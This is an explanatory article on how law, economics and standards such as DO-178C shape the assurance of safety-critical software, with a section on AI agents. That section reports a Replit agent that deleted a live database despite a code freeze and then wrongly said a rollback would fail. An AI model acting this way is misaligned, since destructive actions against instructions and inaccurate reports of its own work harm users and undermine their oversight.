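# Mandatory assurance of safety-critical software: its record, its costs and its use for AI agents

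## The argument about markets and software, and the terms it uses

Mandatory assurance of safety-critical software means that a law or regulator requires the makers of certain software to produce evidence that it is safe enough for its use. Assurance is the planned work that produces this evidence: studying what could go wrong, reviewing designs, testing code and recording all of it. Some version of this requirement applies to software in aircraft, railway signals, medical devices and cars, but not to most other software. A company can sell an accounting package or a photo editor without showing anyone that it works, usually under a licence that promises very little.

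That difference has become part of an argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. Some people expect vendors to sell agents the way they sell ordinary software, with known kinds of defect and no warranty. The usual reply is that regulation has made aircraft software far better than ordinary software. Both views depend on claims about software markets that economists and engineers have debated for more than twenty years.

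### What software markets deliver

The argument took its familiar form in 2001, when *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, attributed insecure software more to its sellers' incentives than to a lack of technique. Anderson borrowed a model from the economist George Akerlof. In this example, a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

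Software buyers are in a similar position, because a demonstration shows a program's features but not how often it will fail next year. *Cybersecurity Needs Secure Software* (Paulus, 2026), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, adds that software has no widely recognised security label and that even corporate customers mostly choose on function and price.

The used-car model assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for security products, arguing that sellers are as ignorant as buyers. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council report by a committee of the US National Academies, supports that view. The committee found that many developers had never seriously considered using the evidence they had about their products'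 dependability, and were not hiding it. If so, a rule that only forces sellers to disclose what they know would achieve little, and one that makes them find out how dependable their products are would achieve more.

Licence terms then remove the pressure that lawsuits might put on developers. The National Research Council reported that software developers commonly disclaim liability for defects more than customers and society expect of other manufacturers. Anderson's evidence that liability matters comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. This is consistent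 with the theory, although a comparison of four countries cannot rule out other causes.

Vendors also have a reason to release software before it is finished. A program is worth more to each user as more people use it, costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy, and is expensive to replace with a rival product. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor gains more by releasing early than by finishing the product first. Anderson described the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational.

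Online updates make the second half of that policy cheap, since a vendor can repair a fault after the customer has paid. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once, crashing 8.5 million devices and causing damage estimated at more than $5.4 billion. Paulus writes that standard verification would have caught the coding error and that best practice called for a staged release. Paulus also reports that such incidents have little long-term effect on a vendor's reputation or share price. Costly failures do not by themselves lead to reliable software, because most of the cost falls on people who could not have prevented the failure.

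The National Research Council gave a second explanation, which does not depend on anyone being misled. It assumed that firms can build software by traditional methods, which depend on human review and testing, or by stronger ones, which use precise notations and mechanical analysis. Traditional methods are cheaper when the target level of dependability is low, but their cost climbs steeply as the target rises. If buyers will pay for high dependability, competition drives firms to the stronger methods, and buyers get more dependability at a lower price. Otherwise, no rational firm switches.

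The two explanations imply different remedies. Better information helps buyers who want reliable software but cannot recognise it. It changes nothing when buyers know what they are getting and prefer the cheaper product. In that case, a mandate has to be justified by harm to other people, such as airline passengers, who do not choose the flight software.

In Europe the liability part of the argument is about to weaken. From 9 December 2026, according to Baird (2025), a new EU Product Liability Directive will make vendors liable without proof of fault when defective software causes certain kinds of harm. The law firm Wolf Theiss notes that vendors cannot exclude this liability by contract. Only private individuals can claim, only for software in purely private use, and only for injury or damage to property or data, so a business cannot claim for lost revenue. Lawyers disagree about whether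 the directive covers software that customers use over the internet, which is how vendors supply most AI agents. Paulus regards such services as generally outside product liability law, while Reed Smith, another law firm, reads the directive as covering software however a vendor supplies it. The directive's preamble mentions software-as-a-service, which favours Reed Smith's reading.

### From ordinary software to AI agents

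A general-purpose AI agent is built around a learned model and uses software tools to do many kinds of tasks that nobody has listed in advance. It might edit code, query a database, send messages or buy things. Unlike a conventional program, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote, an agent chooses its next step from what its model computes about the situation, so its developer cannot predict what it will do by reading the code.

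The prediction that agents will follow the path of other software is based on their resemblance to it. Paulus writes that AI applications are, first and foremost, software. Buyers cannot inspect a model's reliability before purchase, and vendors are racing for market position. A vendor that runs its agent on its own servers can also change it for every customer overnight, which makes repair after sale even easier.

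An incident in July 2025 shows the pattern on a small scale. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him that a rollback would not work, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin tried the rollback himself and recovered the data.

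According to the written account from SaaStr, his company, this was possible because the platform did not enforce a freeze and kept development work and live customer data in a single database. Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but they were only text for the model to process. He had not realised that the database was shared.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Within days the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones, and agent sessions now connect to the development database, according to Replit's documentation. The company responded quickly to a public failure, but only after the loss, and ordinary engineering practice would have avoided the defect. The most effective repair removed the model's access to live data without changing the model itself.

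One incident is not enough to show how often agents fail. To look for a trend, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures that they kept separate from average success. For one measure, outcome consistency, they ran each task several times, took the success rate *p*, and computed (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Across 24 months of model releases, success rates rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. This fits the market argument, because vendors improved what buyers can see. The result could also have a purely technical explanation, that consistency is harder to train than capability, and the measurements do not distinguish between the two.

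### The counterexample and what it could show

But some software fails very rarely. The National Research Council described the record of avionics, the electronic systems aboard aircraft, as excellent, with software implicated in only a handful of incidents. People who cite this record may be drawing any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that very reliable software can be built. The avionics record supports this well, and it is enough to show that frequent failure is not inherent in software. It does not show who would pay for such software voluntarily.

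The committee was cautious about the stronger conclusion that the mandate caused the reliability. It held that a good record is not in itself evidence that the procedures in the avionics standard are necessary or cost-effective. It thought much of the record was likely due to a safety culture of close attention to detail and aversion to risk. The rules may have helped to create that culture, in which case they improved reliability indirectly.

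Certification can also be a poor guide to quality. Some government agencies buy only products with a security certificate under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at the highest level that commercial products usually attempt, which cost many millions of dollars. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities while it was still uncertified, because Microsoft had added threat modelling and automated code analysis during development. Two versions of one product are weak evidence, and a committee member had taken part in Microsoft's work. Still, the improvement came from methods Microsoft chose itself, and the certificate had not measured what customers cared about. Anderson blames the fact that vendors hire and pay their own evaluators, and so can look for the most lenient one.

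Even if regulation deserves all the credit for avionics, it does not follow that the same mandate would work for AI agents, which is the argument's most ambitious conclusion. The National Research Council expected that developers could gather compelling evidence at reasonable cost only for components that are small by modern standards, and it required any claim of dependability to state the environment in which it holds. A general-purpose agent contains a very large model and has an open-ended list of uses.

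### Laws, standards and approval

A law is an act of a legislature. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers given by a law. A committee of companies and specialists writes an industry standard, which binds nobody until a law, regulation or contract refers to it. People often say that "the law requires" a software standard when it does not.

An accepted means of compliance is a standard that falls between binding and voluntary. The regulator sets a requirement and announces that following the standard is one way to meet it. A manufacturer may propose another method but must persuade the regulator that it is as good. The avionics standard DO-178C has this status with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. In practice, using another method can be hard. The National Research Council found that under the previous edition of the standard,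 manufacturers could depart from the prescribed test-coverage criteria only after considerable negotiation.

Certification is a formal decision by a regulator or its delegate that a product meets the safety rules. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator acts afterwards if the product does not. The four sectors differ in their use of the two approaches more than their reputation suggests.

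| Sector | Main software standard | Legal standing of the standard | Who approves | Approval before sale or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | DO-178C | Accepted means of compliance; other means are possible | FAA or its delegates, as part of approving the aircraft | Yes |
| Railway signalling (EU) | EN 50128 and its successor, EN 50716 | Usual way to show that a system meets the legal safety requirements | National or EU rail authority, relying on independent assessors | Yes |
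| Medical devices (US) | IEC 62304 | Voluntary; the regulator recognises it | Food and Drug Administration | Yes for most devices of moderate or high risk; many low-risk devices are exempt |
| Cars (US) | ISO 26262 | Voluntary; not a legal requirement | Nobody; the manufacturer self-certifies to federal vehicle safety standards | No |

### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its specification calls for. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. Security is the ability to withstand deliberate attack. A system can have one of these without the others. The National Research Council's report describes a US soldier in Afghanistan who used a satellite positioning receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike, changed its battery, and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver reset its coordinates to its own location after a battery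 change, so the soldier called the strike on his own position, reportedly killing three soldiers.

The receiver worked as specified, so more testing against the specification would have found nothing wrong. The designers had missed a hazard, which is a state of a system that can lead to harm. In this case, the receiver was ready to transmit its own position as a target. Once engineers have identified such a hazard, the remedy can be simple, such as a check that the target is some minimum distance away. A system can also be safe but unreliable. For example, a railway signalling system that turns every signal red at the slightest doubt keeps trains apart but provides an unreliable service.

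Security bears on the other two because an attacker can break the assumptions behind them. An argument that a radiotherapy machine is safe depends on the machine running the software its engineers examined, and in 2005 computer viruses got into such machines in England and in Boston. The Replit deletion, which involved no attacker, was a failure of safety because nothing limited the damage when the agent disregarded an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues use the words a little differently, treating safety as one part of reliability and leaving attacks out of their study.

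A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council wanted a similar argument, which it called a "dependability case", for any software that people must be able to depend on. Its committee held that software is "guilty until proven innocent", so the developer has the burden of proof. The developer states which properties the system will have and under what conditions, then supplies test results and analysis to show that it has them.

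The committee argued that following an approved process does not meet that burden, because nobody has established a general link between process and dependability. Careful process still matters because, without it, nobody can trust that the software in service is the software the developer tested. The committee applied this criticism to certification schemes that grade software by the harm its failure could do and prescribe more work for higher grades. It warned that completing this work does not show that the failure rate is very low.

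## Grading software by the harm it can cause, and why testing cannot prove the highest grade

Engineers in all four sectors grade software in much the same way, using schemes of the kind that the National Research Council criticised. They list the ways a system could fail, rate the harm each failure could do, give the software a grade called an integrity level, and do more assurance work on software with a higher grade.

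In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby gives the example of fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. An automatic system that detects and puts out fires reduces this hazard, but it can fail too, so the engineers must also study its failures. They consider loss of function as well as wrong and unwanted actions, which are often more dangerous.

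The grade then sets the amount of work. DO-178B, the previous edition of the avionics standard, had 66 objectives, such as completing a review or linking each requirement to its tests. Developers had to meet all 66 for software at the highest level, 65 at the second, 57 at the third, 28 at the fourth and none at the lowest.

### Four scales that do not line up

| Scale | Sector | Lowest to highest grade | What sets the grade |
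|---|---|---|---|
| Design assurance level (DAL) | Aircraft | E to A | Severity of the failure's effect on the aircraft and people |
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Railways | 1 to 4 | How rare dangerous failures have to be |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Cars | A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Software safety class | Medical devices | A to C | Worst injury that the software could contribute to |

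The letter A marks the most demanding grade for aircraft software but the least demanding for software in cars and medical devices.

The medical scale is the simplest. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could cause a serious injury or death. Engineers classifying a program must assume that it will fail, so they do not have to estimate how likely failure is.

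The railway standards take their scale from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which gives each grade a numerical range. A function that runs continuously at SIL 4 should have a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours, and each lower grade allows ten times as many failures.

Car makers consider exposure and controllability as well as severity, according to the testing institute SIQ's *Comparative Overview of Safety Standards Across Domains* (2024). Exposure is how often a car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability is how likely the driver or someone else is to avoid the harm. A failure gets ASIL D if it could kill, the situation arises on most journeys and few drivers could avoid the harm. If almost any driver could avoid it, the grade falls to B, so the grade depends partly on an assumption about the driver.

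The scales measure different things, so they cannot be converted exactly into one another. *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* (Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues, 2019) compared six standards and offered only tentative equivalences.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation has the most explicit numerical targets. The FAA's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five classes of failure, each corresponding to a software level.

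| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
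| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The regulation requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby shows how to turn this into a number. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about 10 million hours in total, so catastrophic failures of all kinds must happen less than about once in 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, that limit must be divided among 100 kinds of failure. Each kind must therefore happen less than about once in a billion hours of flight.

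The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic condition dates from the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one in 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Checking that total for every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

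Both derivations assume 100 conditions, which is a round number rather than a count. The fleet in Rushby's example is small by current standards, since manufacturers now build thousands of aircraft of one type. At the same rate of use, 5,000 aircraft would fly about 500 million hours. If all 100 conditions occurred as often as the limit allows, that fleet would have about 50 catastrophes. The FAA keeps the limit because service experience under it has been acceptable, and states that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

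### How much testing the target would need

If a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). This probability equals 5% when *λ* = ln 20 / *T*, or about 3/*T*. At any higher rate, a failure-free test of *T* hours would have had less than a 5% chance, so after such a test 3/*T* is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

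To support a target of one failure in a billion hours, testing has to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. For 99% confidence, it has to run for 4.6 billion hours instead (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*). Any failure during the test, or any change to the software, normally means starting again.

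Flight experience cannot prove that the software meets the target either. If Rushby's whole fleet retired after 10 million hours without a catastrophic failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three in 10 million per hour, 300 times the target.

Less strict targets are much easier to test. Showing that software fails no more than once in 100,000 hours on average takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 machines could complete in about four months. Testing becomes impractical at some point between the lowest grades and the highest.

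In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. For a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that the average wait for a single failure would be about 1.1 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

Running tests faster than real time helps only when a system rarely receives inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. But a flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, and engineers cannot lower that rate.

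Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models. Developers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and continue, then use the model to extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six successive fixes. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, the figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These calculations generously assume that the trend continues unchanged at failure rates where nobody has observed it.

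### Why several versions do not rescue the calculation

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by duplicating parts. If two computers fail independently, the probability that both fail together is the product of two small probabilities. In the software equivalent, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each output.

Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that each fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, and each version needs only a feasible amount of testing. Without independence, the same three versions could fail together as often as once in 100 hours, or might never do so.

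The argument therefore depends on the versions failing independently, which testing cannot establish. Engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail on the same input, and these joint failures must be at least as rare as failures of the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still find no joint failures, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

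John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately still make some of the same mistakes, and an error in the shared specification affects every version.

Voting among separately written versions of a program can still make software more reliable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data by Les Hatton, who found that three voting versions were five to nine times more reliable than one. That gain is useful but too small to close the gap between feasible testing and the aviation target, which is a factor of thousands or more. The paper also reports that European and US aviation regulators disagree about how far to rely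 on separately written software.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. They found that combining testing with reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice supported stronger claims than any one of these alone, but often still fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. In that case, they argued, society could accept limited confidence in the system, set a less strict requirement or not use the system. They saw this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

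Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the longer a test runs, the more its value depends on whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can practically collect, and is not a fixed number, as their work was commonly read to say.

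### Whether software has a failure rate at all

These calculations treat software failures as random events, which some engineers reject. Metal parts corrode and crack at measurable rates, but a program given the same input in the same state always does the same thing. Tudor (2015) wrote in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't".

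Daniels and Tudor support this with examples. A program with a 16-bit counter can work correctly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. In both cases, a long record without failures would create confidence just before a certain failure. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that any copy will run for two hours.

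The statistical school accepts that programs are deterministic. It models the uncertainty about when the outside world will next supply an input that the program handles wrongly. Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the counter and leap-year examples break the method's conditions. A valid series of trials needs a defined starting state, and the result of one trial must not affect the next. Resetting the memory before each run would meet those conditions in the counter example. In the leap-year example the date is an input, so a test that never includes 29 February gives no evidence of how the program behaves on that day.

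*A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives a case where the method worked. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. Testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this limit. By the 3/*T* rule, with demands in place of hours, about 3,000 demands without a failure would give 95% confidence.

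For modest targets like this one, the statistical school has the better argument, since a method is not invalid because people can misuse it. But the method's conditions are hard to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, which would also constrain any attempt to certify AI statistically. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Ladkin also agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot just take the required hours from the IEC 61508 table and apply them to their own software.

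The dispute matters less for the highest grade, because both sides accept that testing cannot demonstrate the target before a system enters service. They disagree about what can replace testing. Daniels and Tudor cite nearly 30 years of good service by software built to the avionics standard, and favour more use of formal proof. Littlewood and Strigini reply that citing this record is itself a statistical argument, and an incomplete one, because it would have to show that the systems met the one-in-a-billion target and that following the standard was the reason.

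### Why regulators judge how software was built

Regulators have had to settle for other evidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers use development assurance instead, which means disciplined work to prevent and find errors in requirements, design and code. The more severe a possible failure, the more rigorous that work has to be. The grade therefore measures effort and evidence. DO-178C, like the National Research Council, warns against inferring a failure rate from the grade.

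Aircraft systems have target failure rates, but the extra work at higher software levels consists of more checks that the software is correct. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is not obvious why more checking should make software suitable for uses where failures must be a hundred times rarer.

One answer is that the checks raise the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, including faults in its requirements. Software without such faults will never cause a dangerous failure. If engineers could justify 99% confidence that a program is free of them, the chance of even one dangerous failure in the life of the fleet would be at most 1%, whether the fleet flew a million hours or a billion. The 99% would be a judgement about the quality of the work, not a test result. Rushby has nonetheless used this reasoning to estimate what DO-178B achieves.

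Assurance standards are also hard to evaluate. Developers of safety-critical software expect to find no faults in the finished product and no failures in service. Rushby points out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that researchers therefore cannot evaluate a standard by measuring how much it reduces faults or failures. Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked, and that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what building software to a given SIL proved about its dependability.

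## Avionics: how DO-178C takes software from requirement to approval

Makers of airliner software usually produce this kind of evidence by following DO-178C. RTCA, a US non-profit, published the standard in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard covers only software. Before the process begins, other engineers decide what the software has to do, and the FAA approves the software only as part of an aircraft or engine.

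A function that automatically limits an airliner's pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizon, shows how the steps fit together. If the nose rises too far, the wings can lose lift, so the function reads the aircraft's sensors and, when necessary, lowers the nose by moving the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The figures in this example are illustrative.

### From hazard to approval

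Safety engineers begin with the whole aircraft, usually following a guideline called ARP 4761. They consider what would happen if the pitch limit failed to act, acted too strongly or acted at the wrong time. Pushing the nose down just after take-off could destroy the aircraft, so they classify that failure as catastrophic and the software as Level A. They may then change the design to make the hazard rarer or less severe, for example by comparing several sensors or restricting how far the function can move the elevator. They produce a safety assessment and a set of system requirements, and allocate some of those requirements to software. One such requirement might be that the aircraft must not pitch up beyond 30 degrees in flight.

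DO-178C applies from this point. The software team writes plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. It also writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which it explains to the FAA how it intends to meet the standard.

The team then turns the system requirement into high-level software requirements. For example, the software must command the nose down if the aircraft is in flight and its pitch is either above 25 degrees or rising faster than 5 degrees a second. The team records these requirements in a document called Software Requirements Data. Reviewers check that they are accurate, consistent and compliant with the system requirements, then record the outcome in the Software Verification Results.

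Some software requirements, called derived requirements, do not come from any system requirement. For example, the team might decide that the software should ignore a pitch reading that jumps by 10 degrees between two samples, because the sensor has probably failed. Ignoring the jump could be dangerous if it were real, so the team must report the requirement to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

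Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. For the pitch limit, they would give the sampling rate, the units and the exact calculations. Together with the software's architecture, they make up the Design Description. Programmers write the source code from this description, and a compiler translates the code into the program that runs on the aircraft's computer.

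Testers derive their tests from the requirements, because tests based on the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does, including its mistakes. They try pitch angles just below and just above 25 degrees, then abnormal inputs such as a dead sensor or an impossible reading. They must also show that the program works on the type of computer the aircraft will carry. This step produces test cases, test procedures and more verification results. Another record, Trace Data, links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

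Configuration management keeps all this evidence attached to the right version of the software. *Explicate ’78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), explains that without version labels nobody could tell which program a test result referred to, and that without change control the team would have to repeat every stage after each repair. The team also has to record which compiler it used, since another version might produce slightly different code from the same source. The resulting evidence includes problem reports, change records and an index of every item in the approved version.

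At the end, the team writes a Software Accomplishment Summary, which compares what it did with what it planned. The FAA can authorise some equipment separately from the aircraft, but a manufacturer still needs approval to install it, because a pitch limit that is safe on one airliner could be dangerous on another with a different tail or different sensors.

### What each level adds

Some of DO-178C's objectives require independence, which means that someone other than an item's author must check it. That person can work for the same company. The counts below come from *What is DO-178C?*, an introduction by Ansys, which sells tools for this work.

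| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | How much of the code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition shown to affect its decision (MC/DC) |
| B | 69 | 18 | Each decision, both true and false |
| C | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer has to show that the high-level requirements are right and that the finished program meets them, but no objective concerns the low-level requirements or the source code. Level C adds 36 objectives, many of them about the low-level requirements and source code.

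Level B adds only seven objectives to those of Level C. Three concern whether the requirements and design suit the aircraft's computer, three concern whether engineers can verify the design and code, and one is the stricter coverage rule. The greater change is that Level B also requires independent checks of such things as whether the code complies with its requirements, whereas Levels C and D require independence only for quality assurance.

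Level A has two more objectives than Level B and requires independence for twelve more objectives. The two added objectives are MC/DC and a check on any instructions that the compiler has added and that developers cannot trace to the source code.

### Measuring what the tests reached

A program can pass all its tests even if some of its code never ran, so developers record which code the tests run. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) applies to decisions, the points where a program chooses between paths. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

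The decision in the pitch limit has the form "A and (B or C)". A is true if the aircraft is in flight, B if its pitch is above 25 degrees, and C if its pitch is rising faster than 5 degrees a second. Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: in flight | B: pitch above 25° | C: rising faster than 5° a second | Does the function act? |
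|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* independent conditions has 2^*n* combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1 tests. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

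If the programmer forgot C and wrote "A and B", one test with every condition true and one with every condition false would satisfy the Level B rule but miss the mistake. Test 4 would expose it.

Tests that satisfy MC/DC can still miss errors. If the programmer wrote code that acts when exactly one of B and C is true, all four tests would pass, but the function would do nothing when the pitch was both too high and rising fast, which is when it is needed most. Only a test with all three conditions true would reveal the error. Testers working carefully from the requirement would probably include that test, but the coverage figure would be the same without it.

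Rushby explains that MC/DC has two purposes besides thorough testing, both of which arise because developers derive the tests from requirements but measure coverage on the code. Nobody could derive the four tests from a requirement that said only that the software must prevent excessive pitch. To reach full coverage, the team has to write requirements with about as much branching detail as the code.

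The criterion also exposes unreachable code. If no test based on a requirement runs a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose. Developers have to remove code that has no purpose, because apparently unreachable code has sometimes run in circumstances that nobody foresaw. They may keep code meant only for maintenance on the ground if they show that it cannot start by accident in flight.

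### Freedom of method and its limits

DO-178C sets objectives and describes activities that would meet them, but a developer may propose other activities. It does not prescribe a programming language, a testing technique or a form of review. One company might review requirements in a meeting, while another gives each one to a single engineer who signs for it. Developers can also choose the order of work. A team may write the code first and reconstruct the requirements later, although it then risks describing what the code does instead of what it should do.

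This freedom is hard to use because the standard seldom gives reasons for its objectives. A developer who wants to replace MC/DC has to show that the substitute serves the same intent, which Rushby points out is mostly unwritten. For example, a tool that reads the code and generates inputs to reach every condition might test the code thoroughly, but it would not force anyone to write detailed requirements, and it would not reveal code that no requirement calls for. The FAA also requires developers who choose DO-178C to follow all of the standard's applicable guidance, not just the convenient parts.

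A faulty tool can introduce an error into the software or fail to detect one. Tool qualification means showing that developers can rely on a tool for a particular job. It is required only when the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets five levels of rigour for qualification. If a tool generates the code for the pitch limit and nobody verifies that code, the tool needs about as much assurance as Level A flight software. A tool that only measures test coverage needs far less, because it can miss an error but cannot introduce one.

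Developers normally do not qualify their compiler, because they test the program it produces. By the same reasoning, a team could let an AI model write source code without qualifying the model, if the team did every required review and test on the code. The team would then save only the effort of writing the code, which is a small part of the work at Level A.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some of the reviews and tests with formal proof. Trying to prove that the pitch limit's code satisfies its requirement would expose the error that the four tests missed, because a proof must cover all eight combinations of conditions. The proof method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, and developers must justify every assumption. They still run tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the compiler or the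 hardware. A proof also cannot show that 25 degrees was the right limit.

Other supplements cover object-oriented programming and the use of models. A team that checks its requirements by simulating a model, for instance, has to show that the simulation's cases, procedures and results are correct.

### Delegated reviewers

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check that the developer on every project has met the objectives, so it delegates much of the work to designated engineering representatives, whom it approves but does not pay. Some work for the manufacturer and others are independent consultants. The FAA also authorises whole units within manufacturers to do this work. Rushby notes that the FAA does not charge companies for its oversight, whereas European authorities do.

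The representatives normally audit a project four times. The first audit covers the plans, before the team has done much work that it might have to repeat. The second takes place when about half of the requirements, design and code are ready, and the third when development is complete and verification is about half finished. In the fourth, the reviewer examines the complete evidence. In any of the later audits, the reviewer might choose one requirement, such as the pitch limit, and follow its links through the design and code to the test results. The FAA itself makes the final decision.

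Anderson's complaint about evaluators paid by vendors applies here too. Rushby acknowledges that the arrangement can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but argues that insiders know the system better than outsiders could and that delegation lets more people work on oversight. Manufacturers also have less freedom to choose a lenient reviewer, because reviewers need the FAA's approval and can lose it. Even so, a reviewer paid by the manufacturer may find it hard to delay its aircraft.

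### The unstated argument from correctness to safety

DO-178C does not explain why meeting 71 objectives should make software safe enough for an airliner. NASA's Explicate '78 project set out to reconstruct the reasoning for the FAA. Holloway and Graydon wrote it as an assurance case, a structured argument like a safety case but not limited to safety. They kept to the standard's wording where they could and did not invent reasons missing from the text. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised early versions, and nobody at two public presentations strongly doubted that the result was faithful to the standard.

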